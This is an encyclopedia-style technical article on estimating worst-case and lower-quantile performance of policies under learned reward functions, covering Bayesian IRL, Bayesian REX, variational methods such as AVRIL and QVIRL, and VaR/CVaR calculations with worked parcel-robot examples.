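# Worst-case and tail-risk estimation for learned reward functions in reinforcement learning

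## What a predicted worst case means when the reward is learned

Worst-case and tail-risk estimation for learned reward functions is a group of methods for judging how badly a policy might perform when nobody has written down its objective. The methods are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent chooses a sequence of actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. In driving or nursing, people can often show or recognise good behaviour more easily than they can express it as a formula, so researchers infer the reward from human behaviour or judgements. This leaves them uncertain about which reward is right, and therefore about how good any given policy is. A predicted worst case is a numerical estimate of the low end of the policy's plausible performance.

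### States, policies and the two kinds of data

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A reward function R assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value under R is the average total reward it collects over an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below one.

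Many methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists measurable properties of the state (such as a collision or a lane change) and w holds their weights. The value of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts, the expected total of each feature over an episode. Brown and Niekum (2017) point out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this form loses little generality, because the features can be as complicated as one likes.

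Researchers commonly infer the missing reward from demonstrations or pairwise preferences. Demonstrations record what a person did in each state, and inferring a reward from them is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). For pairwise preferences, a judge compares two stretches of behaviour, called trajectories, and picks the better one. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, a method that combines the two by learning from imperfect demonstrations and judgements about which of them are better.

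### Why many rewards fit the same data

A reward that is the same for every state and action makes all behaviour equally good in a task of fixed length, so it is consistent with any demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still needs added constraints to exclude such trivial solutions. Less trivial rewards can also remain consistent with the demonstrations. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls the set of all rewards that the expert could be optimising the "feasible set", and notes that even exact knowledge of the expert's policy leaves more than one reward in it.

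Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward each kind of data would fail to reveal, even in unlimited quantity. One such change is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel until only −Φ of the starting state remains, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Rewards for unreachable states can also take any value without affecting the data. If the demonstrator acts optimally, rewards in reachable states that the demonstrator never visits are almost as unconstrained, and a new policy may well visit those states.

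Often none of this does harm. Someone who only wants an optimal policy doesn't need the true reward, only one with the same optimal policies, as both Skalse and colleagues and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stress. But such a reward is not enough to judge an arbitrary policy, because two rewards can agree on the best behaviour and still give very different values to a mediocre policy, or to one that enters states absent from the demonstrations.

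Learned rewards also have no fixed scale. Multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves its optimal policies unchanged but multiplies every policy's value. Brown and Niekum observe that such scaling could make the gap between a suboptimal policy and the best one any positive size, so they require the absolute values of the weights to sum to one. The Atari experiments with Bayesian REX fix the sum of the squared weights instead. Either choice makes values comparable across reward functions, but the resulting numbers have no natural unit. A predicted mean of 30 for a game policy can be interpreted only by comparing it with the figures for other policies under the same set of rewards, not as 30 game points.

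Comparisons from a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more about the scale of the reward than error-free comparisons, which give only an order. In the usual model, the judge is less likely to pick the worse trajectory when the gap in total reward is larger, so error rates carry information about the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. It also requires knowing the rationality parameter β, which describes how reliably the judge chooses the better option. The model multiplies the reward by β, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every predicted choice the same.

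Even when the weights are normalised, two rewards can fit the same preferences equally well but lead to opposite behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks in which episodes vary in length. Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences do not change. Over whole episodes, however, a positive constant favours policies that prolong the episode, and a negative one favours policies that end it quickly.

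### From many rewards to a mean and a bad quantile

The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidate reward functions and weights them by probability. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the reward posterior, P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R). *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) divides the posterior's uncertainty into ambiguity that would remain after any number of demonstrations and the extra uncertainty that comes from having only a few.

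In practice, the posterior is usually a long list of reward functions that a sampling algorithm draws in proportion to their probability. Evaluating a policy under each reward gives a list of values, and their average is the predicted mean. The lower quantile, or 0.05-VaR (value at risk), is the value that the policy falls below with 5% probability. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst values, such as the lowest 5%. For each reward, policy loss is the optimal policy's value minus the evaluated policy's value, so it is never negative.

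A "worst case" in this literature is therefore a bad quantile under the posterior, not the worst reward that anyone could imagine. As a baseline, Brown and Niekum derive a bound for the absolute worst case, which puts the entire weight of the reward on the one feature where the policy's feature counts differ most from the demonstrator's. This bound needs no posterior, but the reward behind it may be extremely unlikely given what the demonstrator did. Planning against such rewards also makes the policy overly cautious. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. A quantile gives the lava less weight the less probable it is, but it is reliable only if the posterior assigns sensible probabilities.

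### A worked example with ten rewards

Suppose a robot carries parcels between two buildings, and after some demonstrations ten reward functions, all on a common scale, are equally likely. The robot can take a short route over the grass or a long one past a loading bay. The short route has a value of 3 under the three rewards that penalize driving on grass and 13 under the other seven. The long route has a value of 8 under nine of the rewards and −22 under the tenth, which heavily penalizes traffic near the loading bay but doesn't penalize driving on grass.

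With only ten rewards the 5% quantile would simply be the lowest value on the list, so the table uses the worst 20%.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 10 | 5 |
| 20% quantile | 3 | 8 |
| CVaR over the worst 20% | 3 | −7 |

The short route has the higher mean and the lower quantile. Somebody who looked only at the quantile would choose the long route and never see the −22, because it makes up only a tenth of the distribution and lies below the quantile. If it were −220, the quantile would still be 8. The CVaR averages the two worst values, −22 and 8, so it reflects how bad the worst value is.

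The example also exposes a trap in computing CVaR. Textbooks often define it as the average of all values at or below the quantile, which is correct for a smooth distribution. For the long route, however, all ten values are at or below 8, and that recipe returns 5, the plain mean. Brown, Niekum and Petrik therefore use a definition that also works for lists of samples. For a tail fraction q, take the maximum over σ of

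σ − (1/q) · E[max(0, σ − X)],

where X is the policy's value under a reward drawn from the posterior. Here q is 0.2 and the maximum lies at σ = 8. The average shortfall below 8 is 30/10 = 3, and the formula gives 8 − 5 × 3 = −7.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR for this reason where rare outcomes could be catastrophic. The quantile, however, is easy to read and does not change much with the few most extreme samples, which a fitted posterior is most likely to get wrong. The mean and quantile also disagree in real experiments. In the Atari game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had the highest predicted mean of the five policies that Brown, Coleman and colleagues compared, and by far the worst lower quantile.

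### Three sources of spread

A number that describes a policy can vary because the reward is uncertain, because the environment is random, or because the number is estimated from a finite sample. Worst-case estimation for learned rewards deals mainly with uncertainty about the reward, and confusing this with the other two sources of variation leads people to misread the results.

Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from limited knowledge and aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the world. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the distinction with a biased coin. Repeated flips reduce uncertainty about the bias, but each flip remains as random as before. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of Tetris, where the shape of the next piece is random no matter how well one knows the game.

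For the variance there is an exact way of splitting the two. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, apply it to tasks with a known reward and uncertain dynamics, but the identity holds just as well with uncertain rewards:

variance of the return = variance, across rewards, of the expected return + average, across rewards, of the variance of the return.

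A policy's value under one reward is its expected return, which averages over chance in the environment. The spread of values over the reward posterior therefore corresponds to the first term alone, and a 0.05-VaR of policy value does not directly measure the worst 5% of episodes. If the parcel robot gets stuck in wet grass once in fifty trips, each value for the short route includes only one-fiftieth of the return lost in that mishap, so no quantile over rewards will show what a bad trip looks like. Javed and colleagues point out that most earlier work on risk-averse reinforcement learning instead took the reward as known and guarded against unlucky transitions.

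Unlike doubt about the coin, doubt about the reward may remain however many demonstrations are available, because more of the same data cannot remove the ambiguity. Valdettaro and Faisal's epistemic term, by contrast, shrinks to zero given enough transitions. A separate line of work treats the reward itself as random. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a distribution from which the reward is drawn, and the width of that distribution describes chance, not ignorance of a fixed reward.

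The calculation has two sources of sampling error. Javed and colleagues estimate the value under each candidate reward by averaging over a finite set of recorded episodes, and they represent the posterior with a finite set of draws. Brown and Niekum account for the second source by placing a confidence bound on the quantile, so they report two percentages, one for the quantile's position in the tail and one for their confidence in the bound. More computation reduces sampling error but not uncertainty about the reward. For example, the Atari experiments with Bayesian REX used 200,000 reward functions drawn from a posterior based on 12 ranked demonstrations.

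### Return or loss: two sign conventions

Papers by overlapping groups of authors report the same 5% tail in different ways.

| Source | Quantity | Label for the 5% tail | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Niekum | policy loss | 0.95-VaR | high |
| Brown, Coleman and colleagues | policy value (return) | 0.05-VaR | low |
| Brown, Niekum and Petrik | policy value (return) | VaR at α = 0.95 | low |

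The last row is the easiest to misread because its label resembles the one for loss, but the number is the 5th percentile of return. The meaning of δ also varies: Brown and Niekum use 1 − δ for the confidence in the estimated quantile, while the Bayesian REX work uses δ for the tail fraction.

Flipping the sign of a quantile of return does not give a quantile of loss, because loss is the best policy's value minus the chosen policy's return, and the best policy's value differs from reward to reward. If the parcel robot has only its two routes to choose from, the short route loses 5 under three rewards and nothing under the other seven. The long route loses nothing under three rewards, 5 under six and 35 under one. The 80% quantile of loss is therefore 5 for both routes, although the 20% quantile of return was clearly higher for the long route. A shift that changes every policy's return by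 the same amount, such as the one from potential shaping, affects return but not loss. However, loss is much harder to compute, because it requires the best policy for every reward in the sample.

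## Fitting a distribution over reward functions

Methods for fitting a reward posterior differ mainly in the likelihood, P(D | R), which is a model of the person who supplied the data. Its form determines which data a method can use. It also determines most of the computing time, because a sampler has to evaluate it many thousands of times.

### Bayesian IRL from demonstrated actions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated every action of the demonstrator as evidence about the reward. Their model uses the optimal action value Q\*(s, a), which is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. In the form that later papers use, the demonstrator picks an action with probability

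P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. This is a softmax. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all recorded steps. The model assumes that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy and is not still exploring or learning.

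Suppose somebody whose reward is one of the parcel robot's ten candidates makes one more delivery and takes the long route. The delivery involves only one choice, so each route's value is also its Q\*. With β = 0.2, the long route has probability 0.73 under the three rewards that penalize driving on grass, 0.27 under six of the others, and 0.0009 under the reward that penalizes traffic, where the long route is 35 points worse. After rescaling, the combined probability of the grass-penalizing rewards rises from 30% to 58%, and that of the traffic reward falls from 10% to about 0.02%. This one delivery almost removes the disastrous −22 from the long route's distribution. With β = 1, the grass-penalizing rewards would have risen to 99%, so the assumed rationality strongly affects how fast the posterior narrows.

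The denominator of the softmax depends on R, so a sampler needs it when comparing two reward functions. The 2007 paper folds it into a constant, which would cancel in that comparison. Without the denominator, adding the same positive amount to the reward of every state would make any demonstration look more probable. Brown and colleagues write out the denominator in full.

The prior matters most in states where the demonstrations provide little information about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no expectations about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero for tasks in which most states have negligible reward. For tasks with a few valuable goals, they propose a Beta distribution that puts most of its probability near the two ends of the reward range. For adventure games, they also built a prior under which neighbouring states tend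 to have related rewards.

### Why each sample is expensive

To draw rewards from the posterior, Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of rewards that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step the sampler proposes a small change from the current reward R to a new reward R′ and computes

P(D | R′) P(R′) / (P(D | R) P(R)).

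If this ratio is at least one, the sampler moves to R′. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio, or stays where it is. Either way it records its position. Early positions depend on the arbitrary starting point, so users normally discard an initial "burn-in" stretch. After that, they often keep only every tenth or twentieth position because neighbouring ones are similar.

Computing each ratio requires the likelihood of R′, which depends on the optimal action values under R′. Finding those values requires solving the full control problem, because the value of an action depends on the best behaviour afterwards, and a new reward in one distant state can change the best behaviour everywhere.

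Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation with a sampler called PolicyWalk. It moves between neighbouring points on a grid of reward vectors and stores the optimal policy for the current one. The action values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards, so they are easy to recompute after a move. If no action beats the policy's own choice in any state, the old policy is still optimal. Otherwise, a few rounds of policy iteration (alternately evaluating a policy and improving it) are usually enough to find the new optimal policy. With a uniform prior over a suitably small range of rewards, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. That guarantee doesn't cover the work inside each step, and PolicyWalk also needs a finite list of states with known transition probabilities.

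An Atari game played from screen images offers neither. Brown and colleagues estimate that drawing one posterior sample for such a game takes more than 10 hours of reinforcement learning on a GPU. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century. Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an early version of the Bayesian REX work, that the steps of one chain have to run in sequence.

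### Bayesian REX: rankings instead of actions

Bayesian REX avoids the control problem by building its likelihood from pairwise preferences between trajectories. If the judge preferred τⱼ to τᵢ, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives that judgement the probability

P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ | R) = exp(β R(τⱼ)) / (exp(β R(τᵢ)) + exp(β R(τⱼ))),

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Only the gap between the two sums matters. With β = 1, a gap of 1 means that the judge picks the better trajectory 73% of the time, and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. The likelihood of all the preferences is the product over the pairs. Computing it requires no optimal policy and no access to the environment, only the total reward of each recorded trajectory.

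Brown and Niekum allow the judge to declare a tie, which is recorded as a preference in both directions. The product of the two preference probabilities is highest when the returns are equal.

In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents by game score. They gave the learner the order but not the scores, and masked the score on the screen. The ranking yields 66 pairs, and the likelihood multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent judgements, although they all come from a single ordering. Counting related evidence repeatedly tends to make a posterior too narrow. The ranking also had no mistakes, which one cannot expect from human judges.

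### Frozen features and cached sums

A network that turns screen images into rewards has too many weights to sample easily with MCMC. Brown and colleagues therefore train most of the network first, freeze that part, and use MCMC to sample only the last layer's weights w. The frozen part converts a state (four consecutive greyscale frames) into 64 features φ(s), and w contains one weight for each feature.

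One could train the features on the ranking alone, but with so few preferences the network might miss things that matter to the true reward. The researchers combined the ranking loss with four tasks that need no labels:

- Predicting the action between two successive states, which mainly requires tracking the agent's own movement.
- Predicting future features from the current features and action, which adds short-term changes in the surroundings.
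- Predicting how many steps separate two states of one demonstration, which captures long-term progress.
- Reconstructing the image from the features, which encourages them to cover the whole screen.

The benefit of the mixture varied by game. In Beam Rider, policies trained on the mixture's rewards scored between 5,500 and 5,900, compared with roughly 3,800 to 4,300 for the ranking loss alone and less than 200 for the four label-free tasks alone. In Space Invaders, the ranking loss alone did better than the mixture, scoring about 1,400 to 1,500 compared with 960 to 1,120. In Breakout, the three versions scored similarly.

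Freezing the features limits the risk estimates because the posterior then captures uncertainty about the weights of the 64 features but not about the features themselves. If the true reward depends on something the features miss, every sampled reward omits it, and the lower quantile doesn't reflect it. The method also uses the same 12 demonstrations twice, first to learn the features and then to infer their weights. Brown and colleagues name good feature training as an assumption behind their bounds and leave the detection of missing features to future work.

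The advantage is speed. For a linear reward,

R(τ) = Σ w·φ(s) = w·Σ φ(s) = w·Φ_τ,

so one can compute the feature sum Φ_τ of each demonstration once and store it. Each new proposal then takes 12 dot products of length 64, or 768 multiplications. If the sampler could change the whole network, 12 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each would need 12,000 passes through it for every proposal. With the stored sums, 100,000 samples took about 5 minutes on a laptop without its GPU. That figure leaves out the feature training, which ran on a GPU but has to happen only once. The same linearity later makes it cheap to evaluate a policy under every sampled reward.

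### Sampling on the unit sphere

The sampler keeps the length of w at one and works as follows.

1. Draw a random weight vector of length one.
2. Add Gaussian noise to each of the 64 weights and divide by the new length, so that the proposal is again on the unit sphere.
3. Compute the returns of the 12 demonstrations, the likelihood of the 66 preferences and the prior.
4. Accept or reject the proposal by the usual ratio, record the current vector and go back to step 2.

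The chance of proposing one vector from another depends only on the angle between them, so the reverse move is equally likely and the acceptance ratio needs no correction.

Brown and colleagues set β to 1 and fix the length of w, so the size of the features determines how noisy the judge appears to be. Large feature sums produce large gaps in return, so the model assigns the judge's mistakes a probability near zero.

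The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005 in every game except Seaquest, where it was 0.05. The researchers ran the chain for 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th step of the rest, which left about 9,750 reward functions. The 200,000 samples they report are therefore the steps of the chain before any were discarded.

Even these may be far from independent. In 64 dimensions, noise of 0.005 turns the vector by only about 0.04 radians. On a sphere with no data to restrict it, such a walk would take nearly 1,300 steps for its correlation with the starting direction to fall to about a third. An informative posterior leaves less of the sphere to explore, but the sampler also rejects more proposals. A sampler that has not covered the posterior can miss a bad region, which affects a 5% quantile more than a mean. Brown and colleagues therefore assume rapid mixing, meaning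 that the chain covers the posterior quickly.

### The prior on the worst demonstration

The prior in the Atari experiments rules out every weight vector under which the lowest-ranked demonstration has a negative return, and treats all others as equally likely. (The printed formula puts the condition on an exponential, which can never be negative, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) Brown and colleagues added the restriction so that a reinforcement learning algorithm could train well on the learned rewards. They argue that the restriction "simply shifts the range of learned returns", because shifting and rescaling a reward leave the ranking likelihood unchanged.

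For shifts, this is correct only if the trajectories are equally long. Otherwise, adding c to the reward at every step changes the gap between two trajectories by c(Tⱼ − Tᵢ), where Tᵢ and Tⱼ are their lengths in steps. Atari episodes usually last as long as the player survives, and their lengths differ widely.

Suppose the worst demonstration lasts 200 steps and has a return of −10, while a better one lasts 850 steps and has a return of −8. With β = 1, the model gives the correct preference a probability of 88%, but the prior rules out this reward. Adding 0.05 per step raises the returns to 0 and 34.5. The prior now allows the reward and the correct preference is practically certain, but the agent also gets reward just for staying alive. If the better demonstration had lasted only 100 steps, its return would have risen only to −3, below the worse one's 0, and the probability of the correct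 preference would have dropped to about 5%.

Rescaling changes the likelihood even for trajectories of equal length, since it acts like a change in β.

The sampler also cannot add a constant to the reward, because the reward is w·φ(s) with no separate intercept. Unless some combination of features is nearly the same in every state, the sampler can satisfy the prior only by choosing different weights. The condition w·Φ₁ ≥ 0, where Φ₁ is the feature sum of the worst demonstration, restricts w to one half of the sphere. This does not change the likelihood ratio between two vectors in that half, but the excluded half may contain vectors that explain the preferences equally well, and the posterior gives them zero probability.

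The prior is therefore a substantive assumption that the worst demonstration had a return of at least zero. If a policy collects the same features as that demonstration in the same proportions, but for ten times as long, its return is ten times the demonstration's under every sampled reward. The lower quantile of its return therefore cannot be negative, however harmful the behaviour really is. When episodes vary in length, it would help to run the method with and without this prior and compare the lower quantiles.

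### Ensembles and dropout

Some methods that need less computation produce a range of reward functions without sampling from a posterior. Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward networks with T-REX, an earlier method that fits one reward function to ranked demonstrations. Each network started from different random weights and was trained on different snippets of the same trajectories. The networks could learn different features, so their disagreement includes uncertainty about the features, which Bayesian REX leaves out.

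Five reward functions, however, are too few to estimate a 5% tail. The researchers scored 100 episodes of each policy with all five networks, which gave 500 returns per policy. The spread of those returns mixes disagreement about the reward with luck during the game, so their 5% quantile is not the 5% quantile of policy value. The five networks also have no common scale. The researchers subtracted each network's average prediction for one reference policy, which aligned the zero points but not the units.

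Monte Carlo dropout obtains many rewards from a single network. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and leaving it on afterwards gives a different output on each pass. Brown and colleagues switched off last-layer weights with probability 0.5. They used the same random mask for every frame of both trajectories in a training pair, so that each mask acted as one consistent reward function. Their evaluation combined 50 masks with 100 episodes per policy, which causes the same mixing. They also cite Osband's finding that the spread from dropout does not shrink as data accumulate, whereas uncertainty from lack of knowledge should. Both substitutes gave sensible results for some games and misleading results for others.

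### Working backwards from action values

Other methods keep ordinary demonstrations and avoid planning by reversing the calculation. Getting from a reward to its optimal action values is hard, but the way back takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′)].

If an action has an optimal value of 10, the next state has a value of 12 and γ is 0.9, the immediate reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8.

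*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, an MCMC method built on this idea. ValueWalk proposes changes to action values instead of rewards. It calculates the likelihood directly from the values and uses the equation above to get the rewards it needs for the prior. These steps are simple enough to make gradients easy to calculate, which permits Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to make longer moves. ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states, and it also works with continuous states, but Bajgar and colleagues describe it as computationally intensive and hard to extend to many dimensions.

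Variational inference is faster because it replaces sampling with optimisation. The user picks a family of distributions, usually Gaussian, and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Ordinary neural-network training methods can do this. But a Gaussian is symmetric and has one peak, so it cannot reproduce a posterior with a separate cluster of bad rewards or a long lower tail.

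#### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar applied variational inference to the problem in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and variance for the reward of each state and action, which define a distribution q. The other outputs a single estimate of each action value, Q. For each demonstrated step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), training maximises

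log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)).

The terms favor accurate predictions of the demonstrator's actions, a reward distribution close to the prior, and action values whose implied reward is probable under q. According to *X-KD* (2026), the last term is necessary because the predicted actions would otherwise not depend on the reward. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes a further complication, which is that the reward keeps changing while AVRIL trains the action values, whereas ordinary training of action values holds the reward fixed.

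The weight λ strongly affects the width of the distribution. If the prior is Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀ and the mean of q already equals the implied reward, the objective is highest at a standard deviation of σ₀√(1 − λ) when λ is below one, and the width shrinks to zero when λ is one or more. This width does not depend on the number of demonstrations, although more data ought to narrow a posterior. Bajgar and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a nine-state gridworld, using a version of AVRIL that they had adapted to known dynamics. At λ = 0.1 the distribution was essentially the prior, and at λ = 0.5 the standard deviation was below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. They attribute the excessive narrowness to the single estimate of Q, which ties the whole reward distribution to one policy even though the demonstrations leave the best policy uncertain.

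#### QVIRL

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, instead puts the probability distribution over the optimal action values and derives the rewards from them. A network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding (a short list of numbers) for each state-action pair. Pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated values, so the outputs together define a joint Gaussian distribution over all action values.

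The correlations matter because the reward is a difference between values. Suppose Q\*(s, a) and the value of the next state both have a standard deviation of 5 and γ is 0.9. The derived reward then has a standard deviation of 6.7 if the two are independent, but 0.5 if they are perfectly correlated.

Deriving the reward requires the value of the best next action, which is the maximum of several Gaussian variables and is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Clark published in 1961. It replaces the maximum of two variables with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, then repeats this with each remaining action. A simpler option is to use only the action with the highest mean. When several actions might be best, this underestimates the next state's value and therefore overestimates the reward.

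The softmax likelihood also needs an approximation because the values in it are uncertain. QVIRL divides the gap between the means of two actions by √(1 + 3β²v/π²), where v is the variance of the gap, so a more uncertain advantage has less effect on the likelihood. Training balances the likelihood of the demonstrated actions against the KL divergence between the derived rewards and their prior.

QVIRL does not need AVRIL's weight for keeping rewards and values consistent, because it calculates one from the other. In continuous environments, however, it does put a weight on the prior term, because training on small batches loses the balance that Bayes' theorem would supply. QVIRL also learns its distribution only where it has transitions, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from outside the demonstrations, such as the learner's own attempts, when uncertainty in unfamiliar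 states matters.

On small gridworlds, QVIRL came much closer than AVRIL to the posterior that ValueWalk sampled. In the nine-square example, though, many of the sampled reward distributions had longer tails on the low side. QVIRL's symmetric Gaussian cannot match those longer tails, and lower quantiles depend on them.

Bajgar and colleagues call QVIRL the first Bayesian IRL method trained from raw pixels. That is true only among methods that learn from demonstrated actions, since Bayesian REX fitted posteriors to Atari images in 2020 using rankings and frozen features. QVIRL trains its image network jointly with the rest of the model. With 20 expert trajectories per game, it averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no distribution over rewards.

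### Bayesian IRL and Bayesian REX on the same gridworlds

Running both approaches is feasible in small problems. Brown and colleagues compared them on 100 random 6 × 6 gridworlds with four known features, deterministic movement and demonstrations cut to 20 steps. Both methods used β = 50. They trained a policy on the mean reward from each posterior and measured its policy loss under the true reward.

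| Data | Method | 2 demos | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, unranked | Bayesian IRL | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Optimal, unranked | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Suboptimal, ranked | Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Suboptimal, ranked | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Bayesian REX improves quickly as ranked suboptimal demonstrations are added, because the number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of demonstrations. Two trajectories give one comparison and 20 give 190. With ten or more demonstrations, it does about as well as Bayesian IRL does with the same number of optimal ones. Bayesian IRL cannot use the ranking and barely improves with more suboptimal demonstrations. Brown and colleagues also tried a version of Bayesian IRL that learns from both good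 and bad demonstrations, labelling the top of a ranking of 20 as good and the bottom as bad. Its lowest loss was 0.843, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

This contrast is probably larger than it would be in practice. The researchers generated suboptimal demonstrations by taking random actions, but they ran Bayesian IRL with β = 50, which assumes an almost perfect demonstrator. A lower β would presumably have hurt its results less. Bayesian REX was given a ranking without errors, and all trajectories had the same length.

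For the unranked optimal data, Brown and colleagues created preferences automatically by ranking each demonstration above random behaviour. Bayesian REX starts close to Bayesian IRL but stops improving at 0.034. Once it is clear from the posterior that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour, more comparisons of that kind add little information about the differences between good policies. Brown and colleagues recommend classical Bayesian IRL when there are very few near-optimal demonstrations, but its relative advantage in the table is smallest at two demonstrations and largest at 30.

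The comparison tests only the mean reward, so it does not show which posterior has the more reliable lower tail.

### Matching the method to the data and budget

MCMC over rewards or action values is the best choice when the demonstrator is competent and the environment is small with known dynamics. It makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, and the planning that slows PolicyWalk is manageable at this size. ValueWalk is better when there are more states or the state space is continuous.

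Bayesian REX suits visual tasks in which good demonstrations are scarce but someone can rank mediocre ones. The sampling takes only a few minutes on a laptop, so most of the effort should go into obtaining varied demonstrations and checking the features. Repeating the run from several starting points and with different values of β is also quick, and it helps show whether a low quantile comes from the data or from the settings.

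QVIRL is the more natural option when the task is large, the demonstrations are good but unranked, a roughly Gaussian posterior is acceptable, and additional transitions are available. It has so far been tested on gridworlds, lunar-landing and highway-driving simulations, and two Atari games. AVRIL needs about as much computation, but its reward distribution is too sensitive to λ to support a tail estimate. An ensemble is worthwhile mainly when several reward networks already exist. Strong disagreement between them is a useful warning, but five networks are too few to estimate a 5% quantile.

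## Computing a policy's mean and lower quantile

Once a sampler has produced a list of reward functions, evaluating a policy requires one batch of recorded episodes and some arithmetic. Brown and colleagues use the following procedure in their Atari experiments.

1. Run the policy for 100 episodes and record every state.
2. Use the frozen network to compute the 64 features of each state, add them up over each episode, and average the 100 sums. This gives an estimate of the policy's feature counts, Φ_π.
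3. Write the sampled weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W and compute WΦ_π. Each entry of the result is the policy's value under one sampled reward.
4. Average the entries to get the predicted mean. Then sort them and take the entry 5% of the way up, which is the 0.05-VaR.

The researchers kept roughly 9,750 reward functions for each game, so the 0.05-VaR is the 488th lowest value. The CVaR is computed from the same list. None of these steps uses the game score.

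### Why one evaluation serves every reward

A policy behaves the same way whichever reward someone later uses to judge it, so one set of recorded episodes is enough for all the rewards. If the reward is linear, the weights also factor out of the expectation:

V = E[Σ w·φ(s)] = w·E[Σ φ(s)] = w·Φ_π.

The policy's value under each sampled reward depends only on its 64 feature counts, so evaluating another reward takes one dot product. For 9,750 rewards that is 624,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. If each sampled reward were a separate network, evaluating it on 100 episodes of 3,000 steps would take 300,000 forward passes, or 2.9 billion for all the rewards.

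The saving also applies to small problems with known dynamics, where one can compute a policy's value exactly by solving a system of equations with one unknown per state. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of states, |S|. Brown and colleagues point out that evaluating a policy under N rewards would normally take about N|S|³ operations, but takes |S|³ + Nk if the rewards are linear in k features.

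### Two features and five rewards

Suppose the parcel robot's reward depends on how many parcels it delivers in a day and how often it crosses the grass. Three days of running a careful policy give (10, 2), (12, 4) and (14, 3), so its estimated feature counts are the average, (12, 3). A fast policy averages (30, 20). The posterior consists of five equally likely weight vectors, each of length one.

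| Weights (parcels, grass) | Careful policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 12.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.96, 0.28 | 12.4 | 34.4 |
| 0.96, −0.28 | 10.7 | 23.2 |
| 0.8, −0.6 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| 0.6, −0.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| **Predicted mean** | 9.5 | 20.3 |
| **20% quantile** | 4.8 | 2.0 |

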